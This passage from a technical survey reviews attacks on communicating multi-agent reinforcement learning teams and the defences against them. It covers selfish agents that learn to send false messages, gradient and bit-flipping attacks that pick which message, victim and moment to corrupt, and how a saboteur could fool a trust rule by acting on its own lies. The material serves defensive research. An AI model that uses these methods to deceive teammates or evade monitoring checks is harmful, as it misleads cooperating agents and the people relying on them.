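To check that these messages were false, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct an honest agent's observation from its message. The reconstructions were much less accurate when the network read the selfish agent's messages. In the visiting tasks, the selfish agent misrepresented which squares it had covered, which made its teammates' estimates of the covered area wrong. For instance, falsely claiming to have covered an area could keep the others away from it.

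Blumenkamp and Prorok did not instruct their selfish agent to lie or to harm other agents. Lying helped it because the agents were competing for the same squares or space. When the researchers put it in a separate area with nothing to compete for, its messages made no difference to the results. Members of a pursuit team with a single shared reward would also gain nothing by lying, so an adversary would have to take over one of the predators and reward it for the team's failure.

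The attack also depended on the other agents' policies staying fixed. When the team resumed training alongside the selfish agent, the team's returns recovered to 60.8, 50.8 and 27.1, and the selfish agent did worse than it had when silent.

Honest teams without communication scored 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4 on the three tasks. These scores suggest that a team could lose roughly 6%, 26% and 23% of its return if someone blocked its messages. A team that had learned to rely on messages could lose more if they stopped without warning. In all three tasks, a team with a lying member did worse than an honest team without messages, although the honest team did not have to compete with a selfish agent.

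### When honest messages outweigh a false one

A false message should matter less if the receiver also gets many honest ones. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, using vehicles that share what their sensors detect. The vehicles recognise objects and do not learn by reinforcement, so the study covers how a network combines messages but not what happens when an agent acts on them.

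Each vehicle sends a large grid of numbers, an intermediate result of its network's calculation, and the receiver combines all the grids to locate nearby objects. One malicious vehicle changes each number in its own message by at most 0.1, using the network's weights to choose changes meant to cause as many errors as possible. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

The table shows average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the receiver misses objects or reports objects that are not there. A graph network weighs and combines the messages in several steps, while simple averaging gives them equal weight.

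| Vehicles, including the attacker | Graph network, no attack | Graph network, attacked | Simple averaging, no attack | Simple averaging, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 82.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 89.3 | 12.9 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 41.8 |

In an average, each message has less influence as the number of messages grows. An error of 0.1 in one message shifts the average by 0.05 if there are two messages, but by less than 0.02 if there are six. Adding attackers reverses the effect. With three attackers among six vehicles, the graph network's score fell to 35.1 when the attackers planned their changes together and to 51.6 when each worked alone.

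The attack was much weaker without access to the victim network's weights. Tu and colleagues trained a substitute network on the same task and used it to choose the changes, but this lowered the score for two vehicles only from 82.2 to 81.3. Two networks can do the same task with different internal codes, so a change that disrupts one may not affect the other. When the attacker also observed real messages and trained the substitute to produce similar ones, the score fell to 72.5.

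Extra teammates protect a team from a false message only if they have their own information about what it describes. If only one of three predators can see the prey and it sends a false position, honest messages from the other two cannot contradict it because neither has seen the prey. An attacker that is not trying to avoid detection can also change its message by far more than 0.1.

### An outsider that flips bits

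Wu, Ye and colleagues, in *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, brought message attacks to pursuit in 2023. Their attacker sits between sender and receiver and flips bits in 16-bit messages. It has no access to the agents' weights or rewards and never practises against the real team. It trains entirely on recorded observations, messages and actions:

1. For each agent, it trains a surrogate policy to imitate the recorded actions.
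2. It assigns its own reward to each step in the record. The reward is high when the agents do something that the surrogates consider unlikely.
3. It trains a critic to estimate the long-term value, by this reward, of what the team observes and does.
4. It trains a network to choose which bits to flip. The surrogates predict how the agents would react to the altered messages, the critic scores the predicted actions, and each flipped bit carries a penalty.

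For N agents, the reward in the second step is

r = −(1/N) Σⱼ log π̂ⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ, mⱼ),

where π̂ⱼ is the surrogate for agent j, oⱼ its observation and mⱼ the messages it has received. An action to which the surrogate gives a probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.3. The attacker thus assumes that whatever the team normally does is good for the team, and tries to make it do something else. This is a reasonable guess about a well-trained team, but unusual actions are not always harmful ones.

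In Predator-Capture-Prey, one of the test games, three predators can see all the agents but cannot capture the prey. The agents that can capture it see no other agents and have to rely on the predators' messages. In a second pursuit game, each predator can see the prey only when it is close. In a third game, a speaker knows which of three coloured goals is the right one, and a listener has to go there.

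In all three games, the learned attack did more damage than flipping the same number of bits at random, though its advantage was smaller when it could flip only a few. Random flips, however many there were, hardly affected the partially sighted predators, probably because these predators could also use their own observations. But under the learned attack, they ignored the prey even when they could see it.

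Flipping selected bits also worked better than writing a whole new message. In Predator-Capture-Prey, the flipping attack did far more damage per altered bit and altered only 7.5% of the bits, compared with 38.7% for the rewriting attack.

Wu and colleagues then ran the policies on small wheeled robots. In Predator-Capture-Prey, the capturing robots' average reward over three episodes was −0.71 under the attack and −0.18 under random flips. The altered messages drove them away from the prey. The listener's reward was −0.43 under the attack and −0.21 under random flips, and the listener never reached the right goal during the attack.

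The headline reward reductions of 465% in simulation and 201% on robots are relative to random flips, so they do not show how far the team fell below its normal level. Percentages also become very large when rewards are close to zero. The fall from −0.18 to −0.71, for example, is almost 300%.

Although this is a black-box attack, the attacker needs the recorded data and has to read every agent's observations and messages while the attack is running. Wu and colleagues suggest that malware, an insecure network or physically following the robots could provide this access, and they acknowledge that the team might notice someone collecting the data. They also mention jamming as a danger, but they tested only altered messages.

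### Choosing the message, the victim and the moment

In 2026, Standen and colleagues studied how an attacker that can alter only a few messages in a large team can choose which ones to alter. Their white-box attacker changes some of the messages reaching one agent at a time. In most earlier attacks on messages, the targets were fixed in advance or the team was so small that there was only one message to alter.

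The attack uses gradients, which measure how much a small change to each number in a message would change a loss, a quantity the attacker wants to increase. Adding up the sizes of these effects over all the numbers in the message from agent j to agent i gives

P(i, j) = Σₗ |Jₗ|,

where Jₗ is the gradient for number l. The attacker then makes three choices:

- **Message:** for each possible victim, it ranks the incoming messages by P and selects the top k.
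- **Victim:** it selects the agent whose top k messages have the highest total.
- **Moment:** it attacks only if that total exceeds a threshold.

Finally, it alters the selected messages in 20 small steps that each increase the loss, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. It has to use the victim's own estimates of its actions to work out which actions would be harmful, whereas the attack by Lin and colleagues on a StarCraft team first trains an adversarial policy to find this out.

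### Three losses

The attack's loss function determines what the attacker tries to make the victim do. Suppose the victim estimates that its three actions will bring returns of 5.0, 4.9 and 0, so it normally takes the first. An attack that only aims to change the action may lead it to take the second, which reduces the team's return by just 0.1, whereas forcing the third would reduce it by 5.

To define the losses, the attacker converts the estimates Q(a) into probabilities:

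p(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ_b exp Q(b).

In the example, these are about 52%, 47% and 0.4%. The untargeted loss, which earlier attacks used, is

L_u = −log p(best action).

It increases as the best action becomes less likely, regardless of which action replaces it. Because the two good actions are so close together, the second will usually replace the first.

The maximum loss instead makes the action that the victim rates worst more likely:

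L_m = log p(worst action).

This follows the description by Standen and colleagues. Their printed formula differs from that description. Its numerator contains the exponential of the largest gap between action values instead of the exponential of the lowest action value, so the result is not the probability of any action. The main drawback of the maximum loss is that the worst action may be hard to induce. In the example, the attacker has to make an action with a probability of 0.4% the most probable one.

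The weighted loss is a compromise. It encourages every inferior action in proportion to how much that action would cost:

L_w = Σₐ w(a) log p(a), with w(a) = D(a) / Σ_b D(b).

D(a) is the gap between the best estimate and the estimate for action a. In the example, the gaps are 0, 0.1 and 5, so the worst action gets 98% of the weight and the weighted loss nearly equals the maximum loss. The two losses differ more when several actions are bad. With estimates of 5, 1 and 0, the two bad actions get 44% and 56% of the weight, and the attacker benefits from making either more likely.

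When an agent has only two actions, the weighted loss and the maximum loss as described are identical. Agents have only two actions in two of the study's traffic games, and the two attacks produced very similar results there. This suggests that the experiments used the loss described in the text.

### What the attack did to predators

Standen and colleagues tested two kinds of communication. Agents either send their full observations or, in a method called RIAL, use reinforcement learning to learn which of four messages to send. Each message is a pair of numbers, such as (1, −1).

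In the pursuit simulation, a team of three predators with a limited view hunts six prey that move at random. The team earns 10 points for each catch and loses 0.5 for each predator that tries and fails. In the orthogonal version, agents move in four directions on a grid. The diagonal version adds diagonal moves and lets agents leave the grid.

For comparison, the researchers adapted six rules for timing attacks on single agents to select the victim as well. These baselines chose messages at random and used the untargeted loss. The next table covers the diagonal version with shared observations, with the attacker active in about three-quarters of the steps. It includes the baseline that lowered the return most and the one that changed the most actions.

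| Attack | Return | Victim's actions changed when attacked | Prey caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | – | 3.96 |
| Gradient method, weighted loss | 17.1 | 91% | 2.39 |
| Gradient method, maximum loss | 19.4 | 84% | 2.94 |
| Baseline: variance of action values | 19.8 | 93% | 2.54 |
| Baseline: negative skew of action values | 24.0 | 99% | 3.00 |

Standen and colleagues call the last column a proportion, but its values exceed 1, so they are probably numbers of prey out of six.

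How often an attack changes an action is a poor guide to how much damage it does. The negative-skew attack changed almost every action it targeted but did the least damage of the attacks in the table. The weighted loss changed slightly fewer actions and halved the return.

Estimated from the reward rule, the predators' failed attempts to catch prey rose from about 8 per episode without an attack to about 14 under the weighted loss and 20 under the maximum loss. The maximum loss seems to have made predators grab at prey that was not there, which carried an immediate penalty. The weighted loss reduced the team's total reward more because it prevented more catches.

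A further test separated the effect of the loss from that of the message choice. These are again returns in the diagonal game at the highest attack rate:

| Loss | Random messages | Messages with the largest gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 27.3 | 26.7 |
| Maximum | 23.2 | 19.4 |
| Weighted | 20.8 | 17.1 |

Choosing a better loss helped the attacker more than choosing better messages, which is not surprising in a team of three, where each agent receives few messages. With the untargeted loss, the gradient method did less damage than any of the six baselines. In the orthogonal game, however, the untargeted loss with the largest-gradient messages lowered the return from 42.4 to 30.3, slightly further than either of the new losses did.

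### Why timing matters

The traffic games help explain why the choice of loss made such a difference. Agents follow crossing routes and can only stop or go, and each collision carries a 10-point penalty. With only two actions, any change of action is a change to the worst one, so all three losses push a message in the same direction. But their gradients are large at different moments.

The untargeted loss has a large gradient when the agent rates both actions about equally, and a small gradient when it strongly prefers one of them. An attacker that waits for large gradients will therefore tend to attack when a wrong action does little harm. With the other two losses, the gradient is larger when the agent's preference is strong, which is when a wrong action is likely to cause a collision.

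This probably explains much of the result in the large traffic game, where up to 20 agents share four intersections. With shared observations, the team's return was −28.2 without an attack. When the attacker was active in half the steps, the return fell to −31.7 with the untargeted loss and to −218.4 with the maximum loss. Collisions rose from 0.14 per episode to 18 with the maximum loss. One baseline attack changed every action it targeted, but the return fell only to −29.4.

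More frequent attacks did not always do more harm. When the attacker was active in three-quarters of the steps, attacks using the maximum loss lowered the return only to −177.6, while a baseline that compares the highest and lowest action values lowered it to −261.1.

Selecting messages by gradient did about as much damage as random selection, or more, in 29 of the 30 combinations of game, communication method and attack rate. The 29 include ties and cases where neither kind of selection had any effect. Standen and colleagues report that their methods together made the attack more effective in half of the combinations.

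### Learned messages and attacks that helped the team

Predators with learned messages were much harder to disrupt. In the diagonal game, the best attack lowered their return from 35.5 to 29.7, but they caught about as many prey as before (4.08 compared with 4.07). Under the reward rule, nearly all the loss came from failed attempts, which rose from 10 to 22 per episode. In the orthogonal game, the gradient method had no significant effect.

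Part of the explanation may be that the attacker could not turn one valid message into another. It could change a message by a total distance of at most 1, while valid messages are at least 2 apart. For example, it could turn (1, 1) into (0, 1), which is not a valid message. The results are therefore hard to apply to a channel that carries only bits, where each value must be −1 or 1. An attacker there would have to replace one valid message with another, as Wu and colleagues did, and learned messages may be less robust to that kind of attack.

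Some attacks improved the team's performance. In a navigation game where three agents have to find a particular place and gather there, the return with shared observations was 1.56 without an attack. When the attacker was active in a quarter of the steps, the return rose to 1.98 under the maximum loss and to 2.04 under one of the baselines. At the highest attack rate, it fell to 0.48 under the maximum loss. The pattern was the same with learned messages.

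Standen and colleagues attribute the improvement to local optima. Training had stopped at a policy that no small change would improve, although better ones existed, and occasional false messages pushed the agents into actions that happened to be better. This weakens the basis of the attack, because both new losses rely on the victim's estimates to identify harmful actions. If the estimates are wrong, the action that the victim rates worst may be harmless or even useful. The navigation results also mean that a small loss of return under attack does not prove that a team communicates safely, because the team may have had little return to lose.

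All these tests used undefended teams with small observations. A filter that rounds each incoming message to the nearest valid one could remove most of the changes to learned messages.

### Messages between network defenders

In CAGE 4, each blue agent can send its teammates eight bits at every step. A team can use these messages to warn, for example, that an intruder has reached a zone. The warning may be the only sign of trouble that a defender in another zone receives before the intruder arrives.

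Defenders can also learn what messages to send. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025) trained such a team in CybORG, using their own scenarios, which are smaller than CAGE 4. The network has user, enterprise and operational subnets, as in CAGE 2, but each subnet has its own blue agent. A scripted red agent tries to reach a server in the operational subnet and disrupt its service.

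The agents learn with an algorithm called DIAL. During training, they exchange real numbers, and each sender receives feedback on how its message affected the receiver's decision. After training, the algorithm reduces every message to a single bit. A 1 is a signal to the others, and a 0 means the agent sends nothing.

A message can also change which actions the receiver can take. Analysing a host takes a lot of resources, so a blue agent can do it only after detecting a threat in its own subnet or receiving a message from another agent. The simulator detected only half of the threats in the main tests, so a warning from another agent could be important. The table gives the average returns, with a QMIX team for comparison.

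| Network | Learned one-bit messages | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −3.6 | −7.8 |
| Small, with ordinary users | −18.4 | −32.7 |
| Large | −26.4 | −43.4 |

Messages longer than one bit did not improve the results. In some earlier, simpler tests, the agents used the bit to warn of activity such as port scans, but did not settle on a consistent meaning for it. The comparison with QMIX does not show how much of DIAL's advantage came from the messages, because the two algorithms differ in other ways and there was no DIAL team without messages. This makes it hard to say how much worse the team would perform if the messages were false.

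Contractor and colleagues did not test this, and no direct attack on the messages of CAGE 4 defenders is known. However, the rules of their simulation show how much an attack could lower the team's score. A false warning allows the receiver to analyse a healthy host, for a penalty of 0.5. If one defender did this at every step of a 30-step episode, the team would lose 15 points, compared with a normal return of −3.6 on the small network. That is the most the team could lose from this penalty through one defender, and the loss could be smaller because a trained defender might well ignore repeated false alarms.

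Suppressing a warning could be worse. The receiver could not analyse its hosts until it detected a threat itself, and the team loses 10 points when an intruder has full control of the operational server. An outsider could suppress a warning by blocking it or by changing it from 1 to 0, which has the same effect because a 0 means that no message goes out. A compromised defender could suppress a warning by staying silent.

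In experiments by Tu and colleagues, honest vehicles reduced the effect of a false message because they observed the same scene. Blue agents that watch separate zones cannot correct each other this way, so extra honest defenders may offer little protection.

Both kinds of attack on messages in transit would need changes before use in CAGE 4. The gradient method by Standen and colleagues could rank the incoming bits by influence, but it would then have to flip them, and it requires the defenders' weights. The attack by Wu and colleagues already works on bits and does not need the weights, but it needs every agent's observations, which an intruder in one zone would not normally have. A lying defender would be simpler to test, since it needs only its own observations and permission to send messages. All of these attacks would fail against defenders that ignore their messages, so a useful first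 check would be to replace the messages with random bits and see whether the defenders act differently.

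## Defences for teams that communicate

The usual way to protect messages is cryptography. Encryption stops an outsider from reading them, and authentication lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. To authenticate a message, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from its contents. An outsider without the key cannot produce the right code for an altered or forged message, so the receiver discards it. The outsider can still block messages.

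Authentication cannot detect false messages from a compromised agent, because that agent has the key. If an intruder takes over a predator, its false report of the prey's position carries a valid code, and the code shows only which agent sent the report. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* that an attacker may hack an agent and alter its messages before they leave. Authentication is still useful, because without it one attacker could send messages in every teammate's name. But the receiver also needs a way to judge the content. Researchers have tried judging it from the message itself, the sender's behaviour and other teammates' reports.

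### A filter that repairs suspect messages

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, place a filter between the senders and the receivers. It works in three steps:

1. A detector network reads each message and estimates the probability that it is malicious.
2. The filter marks the message as suspect with that probability.
3. A second network, the reconstructor, replaces each suspect message with its best estimate of the original. Other messages pass through unchanged.

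During training, the researchers know which messages are false and what the originals were, so they can correct the outputs of both the detector and the reconstructor. The detector also receives the team's return as a reward. They also train the reconstructor to leave honest messages unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

The attacker in these experiments controls the messages of one randomly chosen agent, which otherwise behaves normally. A network learns what to add to each message to lower the team's return, with a penalty for large changes. This penalty probably makes the filter's task easier, because an altered message still contains traces of the original. If the attacker replaced the whole message, the reconstructor would have little information about the original, because the message is its only input.

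One test was a pursuit game in which three predators hunt six prey on a 7 × 7 grid, and each catch takes two predators. In one version, failed attempts carry no penalty, and in the other, each loses the team 0.5 points. The attack lowered the team's return by 40% in the first version and 33% in the second. With the filter, the return rose back towards its normal level. But when Xue and colleagues froze the filter and trained the attacker against it, the return fell again, by about 30% and 20% respectively.

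Their answer was to train many attackers and many filters, in a method called ℜ-MACRL:

1. Every attacker plays against every filter, which gives a table of average returns.
2. From this table, the method calculates an equilibrium: a set of probabilities for choosing among the filters, and another for choosing among the attackers.
3. A new attacker trains against the mixture of filters, and a new filter trains against the mixture of attackers.
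4. Both join the collection, and the process repeats until new training adds nothing or a limit on the number of rounds runs out.

This resembles the burrow game, where the predators do best by guarding each burrow with the right probability. A mixture of filters has to work against every attacker found so far, instead of giving the attacker one fixed filter to target.

In the pursuit game, the mixture earned an average return of 41.8 without the penalty and 35.4 with it, compared with 40.7 and 31.9 for a single filter. These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The first attack stopped once the return had fallen to 23 without the penalty and 20 with it, which implies normal returns of about 38 and 30. If so, teams using either kind of filter did better under attack than the team did with no attack. The comparison between the filters may still be sound, but it does not show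 how much of the lost return they recovered.

In a traffic game, the attack lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. On a harder map, the rate fell from 94.9% to 88.8% and recovered to 93.2%, though the results varied by more than this difference. The filter also worked against two malicious agents in a StarCraft team of four, after much longer training. It checks each message separately, so it does not require most agents to be honest.

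Xue and colleagues report no test of the filter without an attack, so it is unknown how much the filter would reduce an honest team's performance. The reduction would depend on how often the detector raised false alarms and how well the reconstructor handled them.

### Comparing a message with what the sender does

A receiver may be able to detect a false message by comparing it with what the sender does. If a predator reports prey close by to the east and then moves west, either the report is false or the predator is not trying to catch the prey. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, turn this idea into a rule for deciding which agents to trust. In psychology, theory of mind means working out what others believe or intend.

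Their agents send what they have observed, in a form that teammates can interpret. The receiver then proceeds as follows:

1. It feeds the reported observation into its own copy of the sender's policy, which gives the action an honest sender would take.
2. It watches what the sender actually does.
3. It uses a value function to compare the two actions. If V is the estimated value of an action in the reported situation s, the difference is ρ̂ = V(s, expected action) − V(s, observed action). The sender's behaviour is consistent with its message if ρ̂ does not exceed a chosen threshold.
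4. It raises its trust in the sender after a consistent action and lowers it after an inconsistent one. The size of the change depends on how many actions of that kind the sender has taken so far, as a share of the steps played.

Agents start out fully trusted, and their teammates stop using messages from any agent that loses that trust. The rule requires no extra training, but every agent must know its teammates' policies, which is simple if they all share one set of weights. The receiver must also be able to see the sender's actions, and an independent party must confirm where each agent is.

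Piazza and Behzadan tested the rule in the grid-covering task that Blumenkamp and Prorok had used, with one selfish agent and three cooperative ones. It did about as well as a filter that had learned what normal messages look like and rejected unusual ones. The cooperative agents then resumed training alongside the selfish agent and developed new messages. The filter rejected many of these honest messages and became ineffective, while the trust rule worked as well as before, which is an advantage for teams that receive regular updates.

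Under the rule, cooperative agents wrongly distrusted honest teammates more often than they wrongly trusted the selfish one. This may be partly because each cooperative agent had two honest teammates and only one selfish teammate. Even so, an honest team using the rule would probably lose some useful messages. Piazza and Behzadan do not report how a team with no selfish member performs under the rule.

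More seriously, an agent can act as if its false messages were true. The selfish agent was rewarded for covering squares itself, so acting this way would have reduced its reward. It had also trained against the team without the trust rule, so it could not learn to evade the rule. A compromised predator whose only aim is to make the hunt fail could falsely report prey to the west and then walk west. Its behaviour would match its message, so its teammates might follow it.

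The rule would also be hard to use in CAGE 4. A blue agent that watches only its own zone would not normally see what a teammate does in another zone, and an eight-bit message is too short to carry an observation.

### Voting over small subsets of messages

In Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), a method by Sun and colleagues, the receiver works out what it would do if it had received only a small subset of its messages, repeats this for many subsets, and combines the answers. A false message affects only the subsets that contain it, and the method does not try to identify who sent it.

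The policy trains without an attacker. At each step, it receives its own observation and k randomly chosen messages, so it learns to act on incomplete information. After training, the same policy runs once for every possible subset of k messages. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, it takes the action chosen in the most runs. If its action consists of continuous numbers, such as an acceleration in two directions, it takes the median of each number across the runs.

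A team of N agents gives each receiver N − 1 messages. Suppose that C of them are false, and that the attacker can write anything it likes in them. The number of subsets of size k is C(N − 1, k), in the notation used earlier for choosing predators. A subset is clean if all its messages come from the N − 1 − C honest ones, so there are C(N − 1 − C, k) clean subsets. The condition for continuous actions is that they form a majority:

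C(N − 1 − C, k) > ½ · C(N − 1, k).

With eight messages, two of them false, there are 28 possible subsets of two. The six honest messages form 15 of these pairs, so just over half of the subsets are clean. Subsets of three fail the condition because only 20 of 56 are clean. Adding a third message gives each subset one more chance to include a false one.

| Messages per subset | Subsets | Clean subsets | Condition for continuous actions | Votes the winning action needs, for discrete actions |
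|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | Met | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | Met | 14 |
| 3 | 56 | 20 | Not met | 37 |

A majority of clean subsets is enough to keep the median between the lowest and highest speeds they recommend, whatever the attacker does. For example, if all 13 contaminated subsets recommend an extremely high speed, the 15 clean recommendations are the lowest of the 28. The median is halfway between the 14th and 15th lowest, which are both clean.

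Subsets of one message always meet the condition if fewer than half the messages are false. Larger subsets let the policy use more information, but the defence then tolerates fewer false messages.

### Why discrete actions need a stronger condition

A clean majority is not enough when the agent chooses from a list of actions, because the clean subsets may vote for different ones. If six of the 15 clean subsets vote north, five east and four west, an attacker can make south win by getting all 13 contaminated subsets to vote for it.

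The condition for discrete actions is therefore that the winning action receives more votes than there are contaminated subsets:

votes for the winner > C(N − 1, k) − C(N − 1 − C, k).

In the example, the winner needs at least 14 votes, and only 13 can come from contaminated subsets, so at least one clean subset must support it. The agent can check this at every step by counting votes, provided it has a reliable upper limit on the number of false messages. If the attacker casts all 13 contaminated votes for other choices, an honest choice wins only if at least 14 of the 15 clean subsets support it.

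### What the guarantee buys

The guarantee keeps the agent from taking an action that no clean subset supports, but the attacker can still influence which supported action the agent takes. Suppose 13 clean subsets vote north and two vote west. If all 13 contaminated subsets vote west, west wins by 15 votes to 13 and passes the check. Without the attack, the agent would probably have gone north.

For discrete actions, Sun and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the return. If both conditions hold at every step, the attacked agent's return is at least as high as the same policy's return in its worst possible run with randomly chosen clean subsets. That worst return may be well below the policy's average.

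For continuous actions, the median may be a compromise that nobody recommended. If some clean subsets steer a predator to the left of an obstacle and others to the right, the median may send it straight ahead. Sun and colleagues allow for such cases by limiting the loss of expected return to

(ε_R + γ·V_max·ε_P)/(1 − γ).

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions within the clean range, ε_P measures how differently such actions can change the next state, and V_max is the largest return in absolute value. The bound is useful when the clean subsets nearly agree. With γ = 0.95 and ε_P = 0.1, the second term alone is 1.9 times V_max. Returns can differ by at most twice V_max anyway, so the bound is then almost uninformative.

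Both guarantees apply to one receiver at a time, while the other agents follow fixed policies, and both depend on the limit on false messages. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) aims for guaranteed lower bounds without that limit. This would require another restriction, such as a limit on how much each message can change, because messages are useless to a receiver if an attacker can change every one arbitrarily.

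### How voting performed

In one test, which used the same numbers as the worked example, nine agents searched for food of their own colour and told one another where they had seen it. Each agent received eight messages, and AME used subsets of two. In another test, ten distributors shared information about customer demand. Some of the attackers used reinforcement learning to find the false messages that would lower the victim's reward most.

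With one or two false messages, AME earned about as much as it did without an attack. Undefended agents lost much of their reward, and sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages at all. AME also beat the undefended agents when there were three false messages, more than its guarantee allows. The guarantee assumes that the attacker fully controls every contaminated subset, which is unlikely in practice. In the worked example, 12 of the 13 contaminated pairs also contain an honest message.

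Voting takes more computation because the agent must run its policy 28 times per step with eight messages and 36 times with nine. A larger team can use a random sample of the subsets, but this weakens the guarantee considerably. With a sample of five from the 28, a safe median is guaranteed with a probability of only about 57% per step. In the food game, even a single random subset was much safer than no defence, so the protection in practice again exceeded the theoretical guarantee.

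Sun and colleagues found that small subsets reduced the reward when there was no attack. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested AME in three games, including a version of the food game, and found that it performed poorly without an attack (*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*). Team size may explain some of the difference, since their teams had five agents. Each agent receives four messages, and if one could be false, three of the six possible pairs contain no false message. That is not a majority, so the guarantee for continuous actions would require the agent to consider one message at a time.

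The two studies also differ on retraining against false messages. Sun and colleagues found it no better than having no defence, while Yu and colleagues found it fairly reliable, although it slightly reduced normal performance. Sun and colleagues attribute their result to the number of agents, the large changes to the messages and the victim's uncertainty about which messages are false.

An attacker limited to two false messages would want to pick the two that matter most. Standen and colleagues developed a way to do this in 2026, but they tested it only on teams that did not vote, so its effect on teams that vote is unknown.

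### When only one teammate has seen the prey

Yu and colleagues attribute AME's poor performance when there is no attack to its reliance on consensus, which keeps agents from using information that only one of them has. In the worked example, if one of the eight teammates has seen the prey, its message appears in seven of the 28 pairs. If most of the other 21 pairs produce votes for searching elsewhere, they outvote the true report, just as they would a false one.

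A pursuit team may be too small for the guarantee, which requires that fewer than half of the messages each agent receives are false. In a team of three, each predator receives two messages, so neither can be false. The guarantee can protect against a lying member only in a team of at least four.

As an alternative, Yu and colleagues let the receiver check each message against its own observations and memory. If a teammate reports a target in a place that the receiver has just searched, the receiver has good reason to doubt the report. In their method, ADMAC, the agent adds up its preferences for each action:

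v = b + Σⱼ wⱼfⱼ.

The vector b contains the preferences based on the agent's own information, fⱼ contains those suggested by message j, and wⱼ is the message's estimated reliability, between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent has a preference of 1 for north and 0 for south, and a message adds 3 to south. The agent goes south with a probability of 88% if the message has a weight of 1, and 40% if the weight is 0.2.

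The reliability estimator learns from honest, random and deliberately misleading messages. A message counts as reliable if it favours the action that the agent would take without interference. This measures whether a message is useful rather than true, so a false message that happens to favour that action also counts as reliable.

In one game, five predators that could see only a short distance had to find a stationary prey on a 10 × 10 grid. ADMAC performed best overall in this game and two others, under four types of attack. In the pursuit game, it also finished faster than an undefended team without an attack. All four attacks chose their false messages one step at a time, so ADMAC did not face an attacker that had learned to mislead it over a whole episode. A hypothetical reliability estimator that made no mistakes did better still, which suggests that wrong estimates caused some of the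 remaining losses.

ADMAC does not fully solve the problem of unique information either. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a message's reliability is hard to judge when it contains information the receiver cannot get elsewhere. They similarly object that the reconstructor used by Xue and colleagues cannot easily restore a fact the attacker has removed. Xue and colleagues tested their filter on a StarCraft map where only one unit knows the enemy's position, and the team's win rate recovered to about 55%. But they chose the malicious agent at random, so the result does not show what happens when the unit that knows the position lies.

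Network defenders are in a similar position. CAGE 4 has enough blue agents for AME to tolerate one that sends false messages, if AME uses subsets of one message. But a warning about an intruder may come from a single zone. It then gets only one of four votes, and it needs two to pass the check.

A defender can sometimes investigate a warning instead of deciding whether to believe it. Contractor and colleagues used penalties of 0.5 points for analysing a healthy host and 10 points for losing the operational server, so an analysis that could prevent one such loss would be worth doing whenever the warning had more than a 5% chance of being true. Checking warnings limits the harm from false alarms, but it does not help when a compromised defender stays silent.

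## Attacks through shared resources

An adversary can harm a team without altering any observation or message, by using up, blocking or degrading something the team needs. This may be food or space in a game, or bandwidth, computing time or a service that people use in a network. The hostile cars in Peng and colleagues' experiments may have worked partly this way, by taking up room on the road.

Researchers have studied attacks through shared resources less than other kinds of attack, and some of the most relevant experiments include no adversary. Pursuit games have provided little evidence so far, because the prey in SUB-PLAY ignored the food and forests in World Communication.

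### Agents that empty a common stock

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is open to everyone and shrinks as people use it. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a game around one. Agents collect apples on a grid, and each learns alone from its own rewards. The chance that a picked apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares:

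| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 10% |

If the agents pick a patch bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode.

An agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably. Agents in a group did well at first because they moved at random and left plenty of apples. After about 900 training episodes, they were so good at finding apples that they stripped the whole map halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random.

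The group recovered after about 1,500 episodes because the agents learned to hit their rivals with a beam that removes the target from the game for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

In another test, only one of 12 agents had the beam. That agent drove the others out of part of the map and harvested there sustainably, while the others generally exhausted the resource elsewhere. One agent can therefore deny a resource to many others, although this one did so for its own benefit.

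None of these agents was trained to make the group fail, so a poor team return is not enough to show sabotage. A test of sabotage needs to compare the team's return when a saboteur joins with the same team's return when an ordinary agent joins instead. A saboteur in this game could do lasting damage by taking the last apples from one patch after another, even if it collected few apples in total.

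### How sabotage differs from greed

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a stock S grows at a rate of 0.2 and has a capacity of 200. At each step it renews by

0.2·S·(1 − S/200).

Renewal peaks at 10 per step, when S = 100. Four agents that each take 2.5 per step can keep the stock at 100 indefinitely. If one takes 5 instead, the total rises to 12.5, and the stock runs out on the 23rd step unless the others adapt.

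The three honest agents have to adapt early. At the start, they could hold the stock steady by cutting their share to about 1.67 each. After 10 steps, the stock is down to 73, and they would have to cut their share to about 1.43 each. After 20 steps, the stock is 27 and renews by only 4.6 per step. The fourth agent alone takes more than that, so the stock will run out even if the others take nothing.

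A greedy agent has some reason not to exhaust the stock. It collects about 115 units by taking 5 per step until the stock is gone, but taking 2.5 per step would match that total in 46 steps and exceed it in a longer episode. A saboteur is rewarded for the team's loss, so it has no such reason to stop. Training the other agents to cooperate, or rewarding them for patience, would not change the saboteur's behaviour.

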